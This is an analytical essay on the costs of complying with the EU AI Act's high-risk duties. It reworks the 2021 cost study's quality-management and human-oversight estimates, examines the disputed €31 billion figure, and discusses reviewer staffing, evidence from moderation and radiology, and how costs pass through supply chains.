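| Yearly cost | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The yearly cost consists of €9,000 for an audit and €62,400 for a full-time employee who keeps the quality management system up to date. The study labels the employee's cost "oversight", but the work doesn't involve overseeing an AI system's decisions. It also seems wrong to charge this cost to a firm that already has a quality management system. The study's text describes the work as indistinguishable from what such a firm does anyway, but its table and summary include the full cost.

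The firm with an existing system still pays at least €117,750. About four-fifths of that minimum goes on information security and on auditing the upgraded system. A company that already had a certified information security system would presumably save much of this, but the study gives no figures for one.

Many of these items are needed only if an outside body checks the provider. Under the final Act, the maker of a credit-scoring or recruitment system carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it doesn't need a notified body (an independent organisation that EU countries authorise to check products) to audit its quality management system, review its documents or return every year. The Act requires cybersecurity but not an audited information security system, so that audit isn't needed either. Without these four items, the first-year cost for a 100-person firm with no existing system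 falls from €264,400–401,450 to €187,300–287,300. This calculation uses the study's components and assumes that self-assessment needs no extra staff. Makers of AI medical devices that need a notified body don't get this saving.

The study was too optimistic in another respect. It treated the quality management system as one of two routes to approval. The other was for an outside body to examine a single product for €16,800–23,000, spending two hours reading documents and four hours testing to check human oversight. Experts from the medical device industry warned that notified bodies did not offer this kind of examination for software, because exhaustive testing was too difficult and they feared liability for defects they missed. The final Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, so a cheap examination could not have replaced one.

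### Ten, fifty and a hundred employees

Renda and colleagues adapted Cobbaert's figures to smaller companies with a simple formula:

first-year cost = F + V × (employees / 100)

F is the amount every company pays, and V is the additional amount a company with 100 employees pays. The paper assumes that half of the set-up, audit and documentation costs are fixed and that the other half rise with the number of staff. It treats the yearly audit and the full-time employee as entirely fixed, and training as entirely variable. For a company without a quality management system, F is €167,100–235,625 and V is €97,300–165,825. A company with ten employees would pay at least €167,100 + €97,300 × 0.1 = €176,830.

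| Employees | First-year cost in the study | Per employee | First-year cost with self-assessment | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | €176,800–252,200 | €17,700–25,200 | €130,400–185,400 | €13,000–18,500 |
| 50 | €215,800–318,500 | €4,300–6,400 | €155,700–230,700 | €3,100–4,600 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 | €187,300–287,300 | €1,900–2,900 |

The study gives the totals for 50 and 100 employees, and the other figures are calculated with its formula. By these figures, a ten-person firm pays more than six times as much per employee as a 100-person firm, and self-assessment does not narrow that gap.

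But the gap depends partly on the half-and-half split, for which the study cites no evidence. If all the one-off costs rose in proportion to staff, the ten-person firm would pay €9,100–10,400 per employee, around three times as much as the larger firm. The yearly audit and the full-time employee account for the remaining gap. A ten-person company would probably not hire an eleventh person only to maintain its procedures. If someone spent a quarter of their time on it instead, the company would save €46,800 a year. But a founder who spends a day a week on procedures has less time for the product, and the study does not count that loss.

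Headcount can also be a poor measure of what a firm can afford. A ten-person vendor that assesses itself and has 200 customers would need to recover about €650–930 from each of them in the first year, while one with five customers would need to recover €26,000–37,000 from each. The second vendor is closer to the start-up that trade associations have in mind, and it would have to pay most of the cost before knowing whether its product would sell.

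Renda and colleagues expected this to discourage newcomers more than established companies, and some interviewees said they might avoid regulated products altogether. They still concluded that the negative impact "should not be overstated", partly because of a comparison with the GDPR, which a consultancy had estimated would cost a 100-person company €33,000–49,500. Their own first-year estimate for a new quality management system is about eight times as high, so the comparison supports their conclusion only if few companies have to build one.

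Some of the costs could fall with time. Workshop participants proposed platforms where small firms could share a quality management system, and others mentioned Singapore, which subsidises testing for small companies. A vendor could also buy templates for its procedures instead of paying a consultant to write them. The study doesn't estimate these savings or the revenue a company loses while it waits for approval. That lost revenue could matter more to a start-up than the audit fee.

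### How €400,000 and €31 billion came about

In 2021, Mueller's report for the Center for Data Innovation made the study controversial. Mueller wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of its profits. CEPS, whose researchers had led the study, suspected that the €400,000 figure was the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance (€330,050 + €71,400 = €401,450).

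The sum is correct, but it is for a medical device company with 100 employees. Mueller applied it to businesses with up to 50, as a Commission official pointed out to Tech Monitor. For a firm with 50 employees, the study's formula gives €215,800–318,500, or 22–32% of the €1 million profit that Mueller's percentage implies. If the firm assesses itself, the range is 16–23%, and in later years the full-time employee would cost about 6% of that profit. Mueller's figure is too high for a company of that size, but the expense is still serious.

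The official called even this a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already fell under product safety law and had quality management systems. The official said they would have no additional costs. That contradicts the study, which estimates that such companies would pay at least €117,750, though mostly for outside audits and information security. Mueller replied that if most firms already had quality management systems, the law would favour incumbents over new businesses. Mueller also said that if the Commission really believed firms would not have to pay for these systems, it should offer to reimburse those that did.

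According to CEPS, Mueller probably reached the €31 billion by taking the 17% that compliance adds to the cost of a €170,000 system and applying it to the highest forecast of all AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025. The study's own projection for that case supports this, with yearly costs that rise from €2.7 billion in 2021 to €11.4 billion in 2025 and add up to €31.3 billion. Mueller's figure for 2025 is €10.9 billion, so the two calculations are not identical.

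Renda and colleagues had also made two reductions that are not reflected in the €31 billion figure. They assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and they subtracted the cost of work that firms would do anyway. Together, these reductions lower the highest estimate for 2025 from €11.4 billion to €726 million and bring the five-year total to €2.4 billion.

The assumption that 10% of AI spending is high-risk matters most. On the study's highest investment forecast, each percentage point adds about €313 million over five years, before any discount for existing practice. Mueller called the 10% arbitrary and estimated that the sectors the Act covers make up to 35% of the economy. Even if every AI system in those sectors were high-risk, and AI spending were spread evenly across the economy, the five-year cost would be about €11 billion, so Mueller's own figure doesn't support the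 €31 billion.

Mueller and the official disagreed more sharply about the discount. The official argued that companies had to make their systems accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller told Tech Monitor that this "undermines the need for the law", and the official replied that fundamental rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Both points can hold for different requirements. A lender has its own reasons to demand accurate scores, but much less reason to pay officers to look for wrongly refused applicants, since it never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid. A discount for existing practice is therefore easier to defend for accuracy than for human oversight.

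Neither side's EU-wide total seems to include the quality management systems. Renda and colleagues assumed that every system would go through the cheaper outside examination, which doubles their 2025 estimate to about €1.45 billion. If CEPS has reconstructed Mueller's calculation correctly, the €31 billion covers only the five requirements. Assumptions in the Commission's 2025 document imply that about 7,400 companies develop high-risk systems. If a quarter of them had to build a quality management system from nothing, and each paid €187,300 (the lower figure for a 100-person firm that assesses itself), the first-year cost would be about €350 million, as much as the study's lower estimate for all five requirements in 2025.

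The forecast period has passed without any high-risk duties taking effect, yet Bonefeld-Dahl's 2026 article against the Act still uses the €31 billion figure in its title.

### The Commission's estimates since 2021

The Commission's impact assessment put the compliance cost for all providers of high-risk systems at no more than €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. According to an article on ITIF's website, Commission staff said this estimate left out quality management systems. The estimate also assumed that harmonised standards would be available.

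By 2025 most of the standards were late, and the European Commission tried to estimate what their absence would cost. It asked signatories of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for companies preparing early for the Act, how much they expected their costs to rise without standards. A fifth expected a rise of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34%, or €68–204 million a year, and counted this as a saving from postponing the duties.

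The 34% average appears to treat respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Using the midpoint of each bracket, and 80% for the top one, produces 34% only if they count as zero. Among those who gave a figure, the average is about 57%, which would raise the saving to €113–340 million. The percentages would also fit a survey with as few as 15 respondents. They offer some support for the complaint that missing standards are expensive, but not much for any particular amount.

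Another estimated saving shows that the 2021 figures are still in official use. The European Commission proposed simpler documentation for small mid-caps, companies just above the SME limits. It expected this to save a quarter of the roughly €8,000 that documentation and information cost per system, a figure that combines two entries in the study by Renda and colleagues. For 1,250 companies, it put the saving at €2.5 million a year. The Commission's listed assumptions were that there are 38,000 small mid-caps, 41% of them use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. These assumptions give about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million a year, and they match the published 1,250 only if the 41% is left out.

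The largest saving the Commission expected came from its proposal to stop requiring companies to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, a duty that had little to do with high-risk systems. It valued this saving at €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies, or €223 million a year. This was between half and three-quarters of the €297–433 million that it expected all the AI amendments to save. Lawmakers then kept a softer version of the duty, so the actual saving is probably smaller. The Commission did not claim any saving on human oversight itself.

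The estimate of €1,000 per company is low compared with what AI Pact signatories expected to spend. About 36% of them put the additional yearly cost of the literacy duty at €10,000 or less, 17% at €10,000–50,000 and 8% at more than €100,000. The European Commission attributed the difference to the many large companies in the survey and to training that firms would provide anyway. Both explanations are reasonable, but the literacy figures cover only general knowledge of AI. A deployer's overseers for a high-risk system would also have to learn when that particular system fails and how to overrule it.

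Companies' own figures tend to be higher than the 2021 study's. Bonefeld-Dahl cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put operating costs at €300,000 a year, certification at over €200,000 and staff at €100,000. The operating cost alone is over four times the €71,400 a year that Renda and colleagues allowed. A provider allowed to assess itself does not legally need the certification, but a hospital or bank could still demand a certificate before buying from an unfamiliar vendor.

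## What reviewers' time costs

The €7,764 estimate for human oversight includes a tenth of a data scientist's time but hardly anything for people who examine individual outputs day after day. For a deployer that relies on human review, those people can become the largest oversight expense. Their yearly cost is

decisions × share reviewed × (minutes per review / 60) × hourly wage

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 credit decisions a year and an officer spends three minutes on each. The reviews take 5,000 hours, which cost €160,000 at the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues used. A tenth of a full-time post is about 195 hours a year, enough for 3,900 reviews, or less than 4% of the lender's decisions.

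The cost is proportional to each factor. It drops to €16,000 if officers examine one decision in ten and rises to €533,000 if they examine every decision for ten minutes.

Three minutes is realistic for some expert work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists took an average of 2.79 minutes per patient to read chest X-rays. The researchers hired most of them through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, at a piece rate of $7.50–13.00. If that rate is per patient, 100,000 readings would cost $750,000 to $1.3 million.

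The formula also leaves out the people who support reviewers. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, requires the social media company X to report on its moderators. An edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report* covering April to September lists team leads, subject matter experts, quality auditors and trainers. New moderators take classes, shadow colleagues and then handle live cases while auditors check their work. About a third of the moderators had been in their role for less than a year, which makes much of this training a recurring cost.

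### Too few cases to fill a job

The time for a three-minute review costs €1.60 at a lender of any size, but large lenders have an advantage because they have enough cases to keep a reviewer busy. A lender with 2,000 decisions a year needs only 100 hours of review, or about 24 minutes per working day. If it sets aside a tenth of a reviewer's post, at €6,400 a year, each decision costs €3.20 to review.

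This disadvantage disappears at around 4,000 decisions a year, because three-minute reviews then fill the reserved time. If lenders review only one decision in ten, the threshold rises to 40,000. Sampling saves €144,000 a year for the lender with 100,000 decisions but nothing for the small lender, which still pays for the same tenth of a post.

The figure of €3.20 is too high if the overseer does other useful work between reviews, as most people at a small lender would. The cost of cover is harder to avoid, because if only one person understands the scoring system, a colleague needs the same training before that person goes on holiday. How much cover a deployer needs depends partly on when the review takes place. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace the oversight rules to the Commission's 2020 white paper, which listed review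 both before and after an output takes effect. An officer who re-examines automatic refusals can review the weekend's cases on Monday, although the applicants live with any mistakes until then.

A hospital that uses AI to rank emergency scans at night can't wait until morning for a person to review the results. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 8,736 hours a year, or about 4.5 full-time posts before allowing for holidays and sick leave. At €32 an hour, that comes to almost €280,000, however few scans arrive. Even large companies find complete cover difficult. X describes its moderation team as working 24 hours a day and had 1,275 moderators worldwide, but it listed only one person each for Greek, Latvian and Polish, and one full-time employee covers less than a quarter of the week.

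Small deployers could avoid paying for idle time by buying reviews one at a time. This is already common in radiology. Agarwal and colleagues report that even US hospitals with their own on-call radiologists routinely use remote-reading companies. The hospital then pays for each scan and doesn't need a minimum staff. A small employer may find it harder to bring in an outsider to overrule its hiring software, since that person would have to know the job being filled and have real authority over the decision.

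### Cheaper AI, same wages

Suppose the scoring software and the review each cost €1.60 per decision, so review is half of the total. If the software becomes 90% cheaper and wages stay the same, the total drops from €3.20 to €1.76, and review makes up 91% of it. Without review, the lender would pay 16 cents. As AI gets cheaper, a firm can save a larger share of the remaining cost per decision by cutting review.

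Services that depend on a person's time become relatively expensive as machines make other things cheaper, a pattern economists call cost disease. Agarwal and colleagues assume an extreme case, in which an additional AI prediction is free and the radiologist's time is the only cost of a diagnosis apart from the harm that errors cause. Griesel and Matschak see a conflict in the law. They find it unclear how firms should meet demanding oversight rules in a product meant to save money by making decisions on its own.

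In the radiology experiment, seeing the AI's predictions slowed the readers by about 4%. The same slowdown would add 200 hours, or €6,400, to the lender's 100,000 reviews. AI could also make reviewers faster, for instance by highlighting the relevant parts of a file.

According to Griesel and Matschak, the expert group that advised the Commission on AI ethics thought extensive testing could make up for weaker human oversight. Testing is mostly a fixed cost for the provider, so replacing review with testing would suit a scoring system with hundreds of customers better than a specialised product with five.

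### Moderators at the largest platforms

The DSA obliges the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have and how much of their moderation is automated. These figures show how companies staff human review when they make hundreds of millions of decisions. However, content moderation is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and deleting a video by mistake usually does less damage than wrongly refusing a mortgage.

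TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023, as Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, according to the trade publication Social Media Today, a fall of 41%. In those six months TikTok removed about 104 million uploads that broke its rules. Automated systems removed 94.1% of these without human review. Reviewing each removal for three minutes would have taken 5.2 million hours, the work of about 5,300 full-time staff, more than TikTok's whole EU moderation team.

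The remaining 5.9% amounts to about 6.1 million removals, or only 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators presumably spend most of their time on other work, such as complaints and reported posts that turn out to be acceptable. The published figures therefore can't show how long a review takes, and they don't show how much of the fall in staff is due to automation.

Comparisons between platforms are even less reliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in the EU's standard format, covering the second half of 2025, with the public database in which platforms must record individual moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual even though it made them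 almost instantly. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators without explaining which languages they cover, and X reported slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

These errors hardly affect the main point because the number of decisions is so large. The eight platforms recorded 630 million decisions in the database in six months. At three minutes each, reviewing all of them would have cost about €1 billion and kept 32,000 people busy. No platform comes close to reviewing every decision, and the DSA doesn't require it. Platforms may automate their first decisions, but they may not decide users' complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise those decisions.

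Users exercised this right 165 million times in two years by appealing moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If a person spent three minutes on each appeal, the reviews cost €264 million, or €5.33 per reversal. The platforms don't report how long the reviews took, and software may have done part of the work.

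By comparison, if a lender's system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, having an officer spend three minutes on each decision costs €160 per error, even if the officer catches every error. Appeals are much cheaper because users point out the likely mistakes, but this takes users' time. If a complaint takes five minutes to write, users spent almost 14 million unpaid hours on complaints, compared with about 8 million hours for the reviewers. People who don't know about a mistake, or don't have time to complain, get no review.

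Complaint handling is difficult even for companies of this size. The DSA requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, and KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* lists internal complaint handling among the duties on which auditors most often gave a negative opinion. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms reviewed over 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users choose which decisions to contest, so this is not the platforms' general error rate, but it suggests that many mistakes survive the first review.

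### Recruiters and bankers with a biased AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which measured how well they would do in a job. They also received a loan of experimental money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay.

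The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out both, which reduced accuracy from just over 91% to 84.5%.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic one. The researchers told those with a model how it treated gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

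Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The researchers call this reluctance to accept a machine's advice "algorithm aversion." Participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they preferred.

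The payments rewarded participants for choosing productive applicants, not for being fair, which may explain why the warning had so little effect. But real employers often set similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. A person made every decision, so an employer could pay for full review and still discriminate.

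The participants also wanted to know when to override an AI and whether their past decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes the study, recommends training, clear guidelines on overriding, continuous monitoring of outcomes and feedback to decision-makers on their performance. Guidelines and monitoring are mostly fixed costs, so the expense of making review more effective may fall hardest on small deployers.

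### An accurate AI that didn't help radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues used an AI that was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in their experiment. The radiologists read cases from a pool of 324 past patients under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, or with the X-ray plus the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer for each case.

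Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have a condition and did harm when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%, so they had useful information to add, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

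The researchers describe a radiologist's judgement as

log odds of disease = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own evidence

A radiologist who combines the two correctly has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists in the experiment gave the AI too little weight, so b was smaller than d. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. If a shadow on the X-ray makes the radiologist suspect pneumonia and also leads the AI to predict it, the radiologist counts the shadow twice.

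Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the arrangement with the lowest combined cost of errors and radiologists' time. For most patients, it was either the AI alone or a radiologist without the AI. It was rarely a radiologist with the AI, which is probably what many people imagine human oversight to be.

The AI in the experiment was an academic model first published in 2019, and the radiologists saw only 50 examples of its output before they started. The researchers estimate that if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more patients should be sent to a radiologist who uses AI. Money alone may not be enough to bring about that improvement, because the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

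Radiologists in this experiment relied on the AI too little, whereas the knee-scan study that Bauer cites found many errors from relying on AI too much. Telling reviewers to distrust the machine could therefore improve their work in one setting and make it worse in another. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* also describes mixed results. Child welfare experts have corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, but in the article's own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked.

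### Cheap review and careful review

Neither the hiring and lending experiment nor the radiology one varied how much time people had for each case, and the radiologists had no explicit limit, so neither experiment can show how many more mistakes a reviewer misses when an employer halves the time. The table below uses invented catch rates for the lender with 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong.

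| Time per decision | Yearly cost | Errors caught (assumed) | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | €17,800 | 50 | €356 |
| 3 minutes | €160,000 | 500 | €320 |
| 10 minutes | €533,300 | 900 | €593 |

Suppose each error costs the applicant €1,000 and the lender nothing. Ten-minute reviews would be worth paying for if the applicants' losses counted, since the last 400 errors cost about €930 each to find. But the lender saves over €500,000 by choosing 20-second reviews, and it can still record that a trained officer reviewed every decision. Cheap review therefore tends to become a formality, and catching most errors is expensive. Spending more time doesn't guarantee better decisions either, as the radiologists were slightly slower with the AI and no more accurate.

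The problem gets worse as AI improves. If the system makes 100 errors instead of 1,000 and officers catch the same share, every figure in the last column rises tenfold. Officers may also catch a smaller share. Bauer argues that the ability to oversee a system decays when the system is good, and that no client will pay for this ability unless a contract certifies it.

Testing the reviewers could show the difference, and The Parliament Magazine article calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. A lender could mix cases with known mistakes into the real ones and count how many its officers catch. If these made up 2% of the workload, the lender with 100,000 decisions would have 2,000 test cases a year, costing €3,200 in officers' time. That would measure the officers' overall catch rate to within about two percentage points. A lender with 2,000 decisions would have only 40 test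 cases and a margin of error of about 15 points, too wide to distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a good one.

Someone also has to know the right answer to each test case. Agarwal and colleagues needed five specialists for every X-ray. In hiring, specialists may be unable to agree on an answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. An overseer who wants to protect job candidates' rights can't rely only on the provider's statistical measure of fairness, because EU courts have mostly judged discrimination by context. A recruiter with that legal knowledge would cost more than €32 an hour and probably need more than three minutes per candidate.

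## Who the cost is passed on to

A lender that pays people to review credit decisions will try to recover the cost from its borrowers, its software vendor or its own staff. Nobody has measured how much of this cost firms recover under the AI Act, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. For now, the best guides are economic theory, the terms on which AI companies sell their models, and a few court cases.

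### How much of a cost reaches the buyer

In a competitive market, where no seller can set the price alone, buyers pay this share of a new cost:

buyers' share = e_S / (e_S + e_D)

As in the model by Salop and colleagues, e_S and e_D are the elasticities of supply and demand. They are the percentage changes in the amounts sold and bought when the price changes by 1%. The side that can more easily take its business elsewhere pays less of the cost.

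The formula holds because the amounts bought and sold must still match after the cost is added. If buyers pay a share b of the cost, they cut purchases in proportion to e_D × b. Sellers pay the remaining 1 − b and cut output in proportion to e_S × (1 − b). These cuts are equal only when b = e_S / (e_S + e_D).

Suppose lenders earn €250 in interest and fees on a typical small loan, and a new review duty costs them €5 per loan. If e_S is 3 and e_D is 1, borrowers pay three-quarters of the cost, or €3.75, and lenders absorb €1.25. The price rises by 1.5%, and lenders make 1.5% fewer loans. If borrowers have good alternatives, so that e_D is 3, borrowers and lenders pay €2.50 each, but the number of loans falls by 3%.

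Lenders can move more of their capital into other business over several years than in a few months, so borrowers' share of the cost of review tends to grow. Borrowers may not notice, because AI makes the decisions cheaper at the same time. If software cuts the cost of a decision from €16 to €1.60 and review adds another €1.60, borrowers can still pay less than before, but more than they would without review.

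The formula applies only to costs that rise with each sale. Buyers bear a fixed cost, such as that of a quality management system, only later, if it drives some vendors out of the market and the rest can charge more.

### When only the small firm's costs rise

The formula also assumes that all sellers face the same cost increase. But a small lender that reserves a tenth of a reviewer's post might pay €3.20 per decision, while a large one pays €1.60. Suppose large lenders set the market price and pass on three-quarters of their cost, which raises the price by €1.20. They lose €0.40 per decision, and the small lender loses €2.00. If the small lender raises its price further to recover its extra €1.60, its borrowers can go to a cheaper competitor.

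The result is slightly less harsh in a market with only a few sellers. In the Cournot model, a standard model of such markets, each firm decides how much to sell and the total determines the price. With five firms and a straight-line demand curve, the price rises by five-sixths of a cost that all five face, but by only one-sixth of a cost that one firm faces alone.

An American merger case also suggests that a change in one firm's costs has little effect on its prices. The office-supply chains Staples and Office Depot predicted that they would pass on to customers two-thirds of their savings from merging. The court that blocked the merger in 1997 found that Staples had historically passed on only 15–17% of its savings. However, office supplies are very different from credit scoring, and Staples was a large firm whose costs were falling rather than rising.

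Some small firms can pass on more of the cost. For example, a vendor that makes the only good software for assessing farm loans can raise its price without losing many customers. But a cost that seems to affect the whole market may fall on only some firms. A lender that keeps using an unchanged scoring system from before December 2027 has no oversight duties under the AI Act. If enough large lenders do this, they can hold prices down, and competitors that buy newer systems have to absorb most of their oversight costs.

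### What large labs ask of their customers

The AI Act places separate duties on large labs for their general-purpose models. They must document each model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties do not include human oversight under Article 14, which applies to high-risk systems. A lab would have to comply with Article 14 if it sold, for example, a recruitment tool under its own name.

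The labs require their customers to provide human review. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 applies this requirement to credit, hiring, insurance, medical advice and seven other areas. Before a customer acts on an AI recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one for the work.

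This can require far more work than the law does. The bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day, automatically refuses 300 and pays €5 per review. If six refused applicants a day ask for human intervention under the GDPR, the bank spends €30 a day on review. The AI Act sets no minimum number of reviews. Under Anthropic's terms, a bank that used Claude to assess applicants would have to review all 1,000 applications, at €5,000 a day. The policy waives review for some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, but not for loan approvals.

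The bank could avoid most of this expense by giving the model a smaller role. Anthropic does not require review of summaries and internal analysis that are not themselves the recommendation. The bank could therefore have Claude read payslips and leave the assessment to a conventional scoring system, for which Anthropic's terms would not require review.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". This covers decisions that materially affect a person's important interests, which seems to include loan approvals as well as refusals. OpenAI doesn't specify how closely someone must review these decisions or whether reviewing a sample is enough. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is looser. It requires "human supervision" only for automated decisions in high-risk areas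 that materially harm someone's rights. Under Google's policy, the bank could approve 700 loans automatically and spend at most €1,500 a day on the refusals.

A good reason to put this work on customers is that the bank has the applicant's file and the power to grant the loan, which a reviewer at an AI company lacks. But a lab that writes the requirement doesn't pay the reviewers, so it has less reason to ask whether each review is worth €5.

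Labs may still bear part of the cost. If a bank has to spend €5 on review every time it uses a model, it will pay less for the model or choose a competitor with looser terms. The split again depends on the elasticities, and a lab whose model has no close substitute can leave nearly all of the cost with its customers.

Some customers can also negotiate. OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions to some of its restrictions, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers. A ten-person company will probably have to accept the standard terms.

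It is also unclear how much review these policies produce. A lab can suspend a customer's access, but it can hardly see whether a loan officer read the file before clicking "approve". *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who should review, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system. Anthropic's policy covers the reviewer's qualifications and authority but lets the customer decide what evidence the reviewer uses. OpenAI's and Google's rules on automated decisions specify none of the three. A customer that skimps on review therefore has lower costs than one that follows the terms carefully.

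### How a customer becomes a provider

The law, as well as contracts, can move costs down the supply chain. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. A deployer also takes on these duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, although after a rebranding it may agree with the provider to divide them differently.

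The change of purpose could surprise small firms. Suppose a ten-person recruitment agency subscribes to a general chat assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants. If the assistant's maker didn't intend it for recruitment, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a quality management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and suitable oversight tools. By the formula in the 2021 cost study, a firm of this size that starts from nothing and assesses itself would pay €130,400–185,400 in the first year, before any relief for small firms. The agency would probably go back to reading the applications itself.

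Vendors can influence who counts as the provider under the AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how firms could follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. A vendor could describe the intended uses of its product very narrowly, so that customers who use it for anything else become the providers. The paper compares this to a GDPR dispute in which Microsoft argued that a school, not Microsoft, had to tell pupils how their data was used.

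A deployer has the opposite incentive. Yew and colleagues suggest that it might steer a model with written instructions instead of retraining it, so that it can argue it has not substantially modified the system. That argument might work for a bank that adapts a credit-scoring product, but it wouldn't help the recruitment agency, which changed the purpose of its assistant without altering the model. The paper mostly predicts this behaviour, since firms had left little record of it by 2025.

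When a customer becomes the provider, the original vendor stops being the provider of that system but must still help with documentation, known failure modes and testing. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, it owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A vendor could therefore avoid the cost of helping by adding such a ban to its terms, but it would lose customers who want to use the product for hiring or lending. Anthropic and OpenAI allow some of these uses with human review, so they could hardly claim to have banned them.

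The amendment also covers a firm that builds a high-risk product on a lab's model. The firm and the lab must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the lab will provide, which must be enough for the firm to comply with the Act. The amended text explicitly names suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open-source.

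DLA Piper expects these contracts to divide up responsibility for documentation, testing, logging, model updates and audits, among other things. The regulation doesn't set a price for the lab's help. A large bank can insist on free access to test results, while a start-up may have to buy the same access as part of an expensive business package. The 2021 cost study ignored such differences by assuming that firms along the chain would share the costs.

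According to DLA Piper, the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations. The Commission's 2025 estimate of the amendments' savings therefore can't have taken them into account. The changes could save small providers a lot of work, since a vendor can't easily document a model it has never been able to inspect. They also create work for labs, which can include the expense in the price of their models.

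### A court moves the duty to the credit bureau

Courts can shift a cost from the firm that deals with the public to its supplier. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete information she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

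The Court of Justice rejected this argument and treated a score on which a lender draws strongly as a decision in itself. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant would have no effective protection. The bureau would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

If a bureau relies on one of the exceptions that require human intervention, it has to provide reviewers. Moving review to the bureau could make it cheaper overall. If 100 lenders each receive six requests a day and a review takes ten minutes, each lender needs someone for an hour a day. One bureau handling all 600 requests would need about 13 full-time reviewers and could keep them busy. It would recover at least part of their wages through the price of its scores, so lenders and borrowers would still pay much of the cost.

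The bureau's reviewers can correct a score, but they can't grant a loan. They may not know that the applicant has just started a better-paid job, and even if they raise the score, the lender may still refuse the loan. Some applicants will need a review at both the bureau and the lender.

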